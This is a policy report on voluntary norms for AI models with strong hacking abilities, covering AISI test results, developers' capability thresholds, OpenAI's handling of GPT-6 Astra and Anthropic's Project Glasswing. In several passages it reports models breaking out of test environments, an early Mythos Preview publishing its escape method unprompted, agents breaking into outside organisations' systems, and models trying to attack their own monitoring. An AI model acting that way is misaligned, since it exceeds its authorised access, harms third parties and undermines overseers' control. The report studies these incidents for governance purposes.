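# Voluntary norms for AI models with strong cyber capabilities: what has been proposed and whether compliance can be verified

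## What is a norm for cyber-capable AI models, and why is one being sought?

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find or exploit weaknesses in software, or carry out steps of an intrusion into a computer network, well enough to matter for security. A voluntary norm for such models is a shared expectation about how developers and governments train, test, release and use them, which the parties accept without being legally bound by it. The subject became pressing in 2026. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. By December two models from its rival OpenAI had taken over a simulated company network that British government testers had built to resist attack.

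### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers did not intend. Finding one means looking for a programmer's assumption that can fail, such as the assumption that an input will fit in the memory reserved for it. A language model with access to a computer terminal reads the source code, guesses where an assumption might fail, writes an input to break it, runs the program, examines the result and tries again. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

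A software flaw is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, meaning code or input that turns the flaw into a usable power, such as overwriting memory that should be out of reach. Security researchers call one such power an exploit primitive, and a serious attack usually takes several. A web browser, for example, runs each page inside a sandbox, so an attacker who controls the page must still escape the sandbox and then gain higher privileges on the operating system. Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to do this. By Anthropic's estimate, repeated in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (a think-tank analysis), the same work would have taken experts weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into primitives and then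 combine the primitives into complete attacks. An intruder with a working exploit still has to find machines that run the faulty software, deliver the exploit and move through the network towards the target.

Defenders need nearly all the same skills as attackers. A maintainer cannot fix a flaw without knowing where it is, and a working exploit is often the best proof that the flaw is real and that the patch fixes it. Many organisations also pay specialists to break into their networks. IAPS points out that these exercises cost too much for most defenders, and that the same automation that helps attackers would make them affordable. A developer would probably struggle to remove a model's ability to attack without also weakening its ability to defend.

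Once someone has found a flaw, an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while a defence requires the software's maker to write a patch and every operator to install it. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches monthly or more often. IAPS also puts the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018 and 20 hours in April 2026. These averages cover only flaws for which an exploit exists, so they exaggerate the danger from the average flaw, but those are the flaws that cause damage. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found still had no patch.

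According to Digital Watch, the cyber skill of Anthropic's model was an unintended result of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same pattern across the industry, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. A model that can follow data through a large program to repair it can also find a security hole that way. A norm against training models for attack would therefore miss most of the problem, since a developer can end up with a cyber-capable model by making a better programmer. Several developers have instead tied their promises to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of measured ability at which extra safeguards apply.

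### How fast the ability has grown

AISI's tests supply much of the public evidence. Some use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.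 Because the newer checkpoint had the same product name, a promise to test "the model" before release leaves unclear which checkpoints it covers.

Both ranges were easy targets because nobody defended them and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

The other measure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little less than threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a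 year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

AISI had good reasons not to announce a new trend based on two models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer show where the model would begin to fail. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable across years, which understates what recent models can do. The older 4.7-month figure seems more reliable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar rate, 4.2 months, from separate software tasks by METR, a research non-profit.

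The next large result came on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to seize administrative control of a fictional company's research systems but gave them no method. They devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, by the count in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and the median time at 15.4 hours.

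Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one layer of Windows protection, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

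The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying there is "no evidence" the acceleration will slow, a stronger claim than it made in May. Zero Energy does not support that claim on its own. The newest models always pass the test and an older one always fails, which shows that capability jumped but not by how much, and the test gives no doubling time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks graded by difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, a large but uneven improvement within one company's line of models. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade.

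Such ability may not stay with a few companies for long. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months.

### What sets a norm apart

A norm is a shared expectation about how the parties will behave. No court enforces it, but a party that departs from it owes the others an explanation and may lose their cooperation. A law, by contrast, comes from a state, applies within that state's jurisdiction and carries a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, fines can reach several percent of a company's global revenue, with the highest reserved for practices the Act bans outright.

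Technical standards, unlike norms, specify how to do something so that different people get comparable results. "Test a model's cyber abilities before release" is a norm. A standard would specify which tasks to use and how many tokens to allow, and these choices can decide the outcome. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task for its trend line and up to 100 million on its ranges, where it found that models would probably have improved further with more. A developer could follow the norm using a small token budget and miss the ability altogether.

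A company policy is a rule that a firm sets for itself and can change without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to its models' abilities, once contained a strong commitment to pause development or delay release if safety measures fell short. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made that commitment depend on the level of risk and on what competitors do. If several developers had shared the commitment, each would have had grounds to object.

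In practice, one category can turn into another. A company's policy can become expected practice as rivals copy it, and legislators borrow from standards. A published promise can also acquire some legal force, for example under consumer-protection law, if the company misleads customers about whether it keeps the promise.

A norm is being sought because the alternatives have gaps. Digital Watch notes that no law required Anthropic to notify a government about Mythos Preview, and that the company chose to brief American officials. One developer's restraint does not bind its competitors, and with open-weight models less than a year behind, it can delay the spread of these capabilities only for a limited time. Legislation would be more binding, but only country by country, and lawmakers would have to keep up with capabilities that change within months. A norm can apply across borders and take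 effect quickly, but those who break it may face no consequences.

### Why comply without a penalty?

Reputation is the most familiar motive for following a voluntary norm. Being known for carelessness with a hacking tool hurts a developer's recruitment and its sales to banks, hospitals and governments. But reputation motivates compliance only where outsiders can notice a breach.

Reciprocity can be stronger but more fragile. Each developer may hold back a risky release on the understanding that its rivals will too, so one defection can free all the others from that restraint. Digital Watch reports, for example, that under its revised policy Anthropic no longer commits to withholding an unsafe model if another laboratory has already released a comparable one.

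Companies also look ahead to regulation. A firm that already follows a sensible practice has a better chance of seeing it written into law, or of persuading legislators that no law is needed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and that he hoped for a global agreement. Developers who believe him have a reason to adopt such practices early.

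Market access is a motive to comply because buyers can make compliance a condition of a contract. But a large customer can also penalize restraint, as a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance showed. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Litigation followed. None of these motives has much influence on a criminal group, or on an anonymous publisher of model weights with no customers to lose.

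### Where in a model's life a norm can apply

The three relevant kinds of party are the developer, the host state (which has jurisdiction over the developer and its data centres), and the user state (whose agencies or residents use the model). Their leverage varies considerably from stage to stage.

| Stage | What a norm could cover | Developer | Host state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice environments for attack skills; protection of the weights from theft | Controls both | Can set expectations for companies and for its own laboratories | Only if it trains or adapts models |
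| Internal use | What a model may reach inside the company before release | Controls it | Can ask for reports | Little role |
| Testing | Isolation, live monitoring, outside evaluators | Shares control with evaluators | Directly, if a state body runs tests | Directly, if a state body runs tests |
| Release | Timing, and who gets access first | Decides | Can ask for early notice | Can ask for access for its defenders |
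| User access | Identity checks, refusals, monitoring | Controls it, with cloud providers | Can restrain its own agencies | Can restrain its agencies and pursue criminals at home |
| Publication of weights | Tests beforehand, or a decision to withhold | Decides, once | Can encourage or discourage it | Can restrain its own agencies' use |
| Response to incidents | Disclosure, warning of victims, shared lessons | Reports its own incidents | Can warn other states | Can report attacks and help trace them |

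A model can cause problems well before its release, though public attention has gone mostly to release. Much of that attention has been on Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. During an earlier internal exercise, researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated computing environment. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being told to. Only the developer can see most events of this kind.

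Testing has already harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A testing norm would need to cover government testers as well as companies, because AISI had to pause its own highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming.

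States matter more when a norm covers user access. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored operators used Claude in 2025 to automate between 80 and 90 percent of an offensive operation. A developer can close such accounts when it finds them, but it cannot commit a foreign intelligence service to a norm. Proposals on this point overlap with the UN cyber norms, eleven voluntary rules of state behaviour from 2015.

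Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses control of the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. Any norm for developers therefore has to take effect before the weights are published. After that, norms can only address users and their governments.

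Something like a norm may already be forming in how laboratories respond to incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, published the three cases it found nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and encouraged other laboratories to do the same. AISI reported its incident in August. No treaty or code appears to have prompted these disclosures. It is unknown how many other laboratories searched and found incidents they did not disclose.

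## What have developers promised about dangerous cyber capabilities?

Most of developers' written promises trace back to commitments to governments. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test models for cyber and biological dangers before release, partly through outside experts, and would guard unreleased weights against theft. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger, international group of companies promised to identify and manage intolerable risks from their models and to publish their plans for doing so. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The companies set out the details in their safety frameworks. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before the Seoul summit.

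### From a threat to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the usual method in its technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer begins with a disaster it wants to prevent, perhaps one modelled on NotPetya, the malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017. It then lists the steps an attacker would have to take and looks for bottlenecks, the steps that few people can manage and where a model would help most.

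The developer then decides how much help is too much. It could set the limit by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could instead estimate the probability and severity of harm directly, but nobody yet does this reliably. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

The thresholds concern only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack that shut one hospital for a week would fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with such misuse through its ordinary rules.

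OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs a high score alongside all the other evidence and can ask for a deeper study, such as an attack exercise led by human experts.

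If the group concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews the safeguards. OpenAI's staff must show how they would stop a malicious user, for example through refusals, monitoring or restricted access. They must also show that the model's training, its oversight or the limits on its access would prevent it from causing harm without a malicious user. The group then recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders may test the model or the safeguards, but only if OpenAI considers it warranted and finds a suitable tester. OpenAI therefore chooses which threats to consider, sets the thresholds, judges the test results and makes the final decision.

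### Where the companies draw the line

The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from six member firms in January 2026. Several thresholds refer to zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.

| Company | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
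| OpenAI | Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic | Cyber Operations | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
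| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automates the full compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| Amazon | Single level | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft | Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or helps a well-resourced expert mount novel attacks on hardened targets |

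OpenAI attaches the clearest consequences to its two capability levels, High and Critical. For a model at High, it promises to have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release and security controls to protect the model during development. It also promises safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Of the three dangers the framework tracks, only cyber capability triggers this last promise at High, because a model skilled at intrusion might disable the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

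OpenAI has tended to act before it was certain that a model had reached a level. Its models' score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on one capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. The company then began planning as though every new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

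Anthropic's commitment on cyber capabilities is weaker than it looks in the table. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised in general terms that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. For cyber operations, however, the policy only committed Anthropic to investigate the ability further, and did not specify in advance which safeguards would follow. The wording in the table predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, so it does not show what the current version says.

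Google DeepMind's definition depends almost entirely on judgement about how much help is "sufficient" and how much extra harm to expect from it. Google's published test results come largely from capture-the-flag exercises, which test whether a model can solve a puzzle. Predicting harm at severe scale from those results requires many further assumptions. As with the other members, crossing the threshold calls for additional safeguards.

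Meta defines its levels by outcome, which makes them easier to picture. Its third level, for example, covers fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage. But whether a model reaches the second level also depends on defenders. A model that reaches it against a software maker that is slow to respond might not reach it against a faster one. Amazon's threshold also moves, because it counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available tools. If those tools include open-weight models, which trail closed ones by only months, an ability could stop counting as dangerous once it is widely available.

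Companies can therefore interpret the same test result differently. For instance, success on AISI's Zero Energy range is relevant to both OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's first level. Meta could reasonably argue that the network did not follow best practice because it had weakened protection and no security team, and OpenAI would still have to decide whether the attack was novel.

### What the industry agrees on

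The Forum's report is based on discussions among experts from its member firms, so it records what the companies were willing to call a consensus. They agree that a model is dangerous if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it can run an attack from start to finish without human help. Nearly every firm also treats discovering zero-days as a major step up from exploiting known flaws.

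Members of the Frontier Model Forum agree less about skilled attackers. Most of their thresholds concern novices, and the Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out well-resourced professional groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. Leaving these groups out is a serious gap, since the operators who used Claude in 2025 to automate most of an offensive operation had Chinese state backing.

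The Forum describes testing a model before any safety measures are added, to find its full ability; after they are added, to see how much they reduce it; and again close to release, in case later training has changed the result. It advises companies to use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, because one test is rarely enough. Strong signs include finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware and attacking a hardened target unaided. The Forum admits that nobody knows which combination of results is sufficient.

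The members' published tests are also hard to compare. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that appear in their reports, and no more than three firms cite any one of them. The only one that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cite is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair software. It is even harder to tell from the published tests how much a model helps non-experts. The direct way to measure this is a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a hacking task with the model and others without it. Of the several dozen public evaluations the Forum lists, only two include such a trial, both from Meta. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that companies mostly test what a model can do alone and infer from that how much it would help a person.

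The members layer several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the underlying ability, and further training can undo the refusals. Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, can miss an attack that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces or spreads across several accounts. Monitoring accounts over time may catch such attacks, but it can also flag honest researchers. Staged release lets a company watch how a small group uses the model before it admits more users. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself is still experimental.

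The Forum does not prescribe a combination of safeguards, and it leaves each firm to interpret the key terms in its own thresholds. Its members have no common definition of "significant" help, or of the "best practice" that makes a target well protected. They also do not agree on how to count a little help given to thousands of novices, which could do more damage than a lot of help given to one. The Forum argues that policymakers and security experts, not just companies, should have a say in how much risk is acceptable. Until they do, each company decides for itself, and two companies could make quite different promises in nearly identical words.

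### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the strictest of these promises. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

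OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run, but some Astra training continued where it met the new controls. OpenAI slowed down partly because of the finding about Astra and partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The extra monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

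OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of these during training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led exercises, it also built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

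This is strong evidence of skill, but it does not automatically meet the definition. The Critical threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples concern only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter label based on partial evidence, which was sensible because waiting for proof across many critical systems would have meant continuing to develop a model that might already be dangerous. But the definition is loose enough that a less cautious company could have kept Astra at High based on the same results.

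OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers and account monitoring were left to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when a task was very difficult. With safeguards inactive, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

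OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its cyber functions restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as a secure code review, while OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to advanced functions and planned to widen access for defenders later through a trusted access programme.

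Releasing a model rated Critical was consistent with the framework, at least on paper, because OpenAI promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI both writes that specification and judges whether it is adequate. In November the company went further with GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find vulnerabilities and write exploits and offered only to selected customers it had vetted. That model was also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The 2025 text called for a halt at that level, but in practice OpenAI now sells a Critical-rated model under restrictions.

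### Can a promise bind the company that wrote it?

A company can also change the text of its promises. The clearest case is Anthropic, which made its pledge to pause conditional in February 2026 and gave several reasons. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected, partly because earlier versions of the policy had mixed the company's own promises with advice for the whole industry. AINews reports that Anthropic was also reassessing its assumption that governments would recognise the growing danger and help organise a common response.

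Another difficulty was protecting models from the most capable state attackers. Anthropic cited research by RAND, an American policy institute. In the passage that Blockchain News quotes, RAND considered such protection "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic therefore separated the steps it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take.

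The security argument is sound, since a company should not promise protection it cannot provide, but it does not by itself justify dropping the pause. Under the old policy, a company that could not secure a dangerous model was not supposed to train it. The case for the change has to rest on the argument that a careful company that stops alone may leave the most advanced models to less careful competitors. But if companies can abandon the promise under competitive pressure, it is least reliable during a race, when it is most needed.

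Anthropic offered more disclosure in return. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and procedures for external review. These should give outsiders more to examine, although the policy commits the company to less. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, still lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, in its "weak" category, according to TraeAI's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, after dropping its old pledge. This is only one case, but it shows that a company can hold back a model without a firm promise to do so.

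OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI again decides whether it has met these conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted in April 2025, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not state how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

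OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it designated Astra using the 2025 definitions. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into rules. Its practice had become stricter than its text in some respects, but outsiders had no settled version to judge that practice against.

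Frequent revision can be reasonable. Thresholds written in 2023 would suit the models of 2026 poorly, and a company that could never correct its thresholds would probably make them as vague as possible. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, which show what changed. But it made four revisions between February and July 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept a promise first has to establish which version applied at the time.

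Legal duties may make it harder for developers to weaken or drop a promise without announcing it. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires. The promise to halt at Critical could be one of these, in which case OpenAI would remain free to revise it.

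Companies could also make their promises jointly, so that no company could drop a promise without the others noticing. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards with limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press account, reports that each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a set limit. OpenAI pointed to its own recent pause, which it had made despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

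The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity tracks general progress and has no direct connection to hacking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models to encourage a common measure, but they come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

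## How should a model with strong cyber abilities be released?

A capability threshold determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not who should be allowed to use it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because of its cyber abilities. Three days later it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer hacking requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that both decisions were compatible with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers how capable a model is but does not specify who may use it.

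Developers have four basic options, and a company may choose different ones for different versions of the same model.

| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still monitor or withdraw | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Its own staff, perhaps with a few outside testers | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | The time defenders spent without the model |
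| Trusted access | Vetted organisations and individuals | Can log use, narrow permissions and close accounts | Exploits and knowledge of flaws that users already have |
| General access with safeguards | Any customer | Can log use, tighten filters, close accounts or take the model offline | Whatever users extracted before a filter caught them |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only the copy it hosts itself | The publication |

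A developer that keeps the weights to itself can watch how people use the model and change the rules later, but its control is incomplete. A user who has obtained a working exploit keeps it after the developer closes their account. A rival can also copy some of the model's skill without seeing the weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

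General access depends heavily on filters. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that detect suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and send them to the older, less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic took a similar approach in June 2026 with Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn acknowledged that the filters were deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work. Existing users of Mythos Preview could upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5.

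Three days after the launch, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline when the government responded with export controls. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, it could not have withdrawn them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its defensive programme for Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test compiled programs and simulate attacks on their systems. It promised up to $100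 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic selected members largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gained access. Axios reports that organisations had by then been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months.

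The first results were impressive, though the participants reported most of them. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures until the details are public.

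### Reporting a flaw without arming attackers

Those details come out slowly because of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual procedure for reporting flaws. The finder first tells the software's maintainer in private. The maintainer confirms the problem, then writes and releases a patch, often with a public advisory. The finder publishes the technical details later, by convention 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention. The deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, and the delay gives users time to update before attackers learn how the flaw works.

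Anthropic also made some of its unpublished claims checkable. For many flaws it could not yet describe publicly, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but even a small change to them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April.

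Outside reviewers provided better evidence on open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings were much less reliable than its identification of flaws. Anthropic projected that the 6,202 reports would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming the unexamined reports were as accurate as the examined ones.

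Repairs were far behind. Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 2% of the projected total. It was still early in the 90-day window, and the true number of patches was probably higher because some maintainers patch without an advisory. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports.

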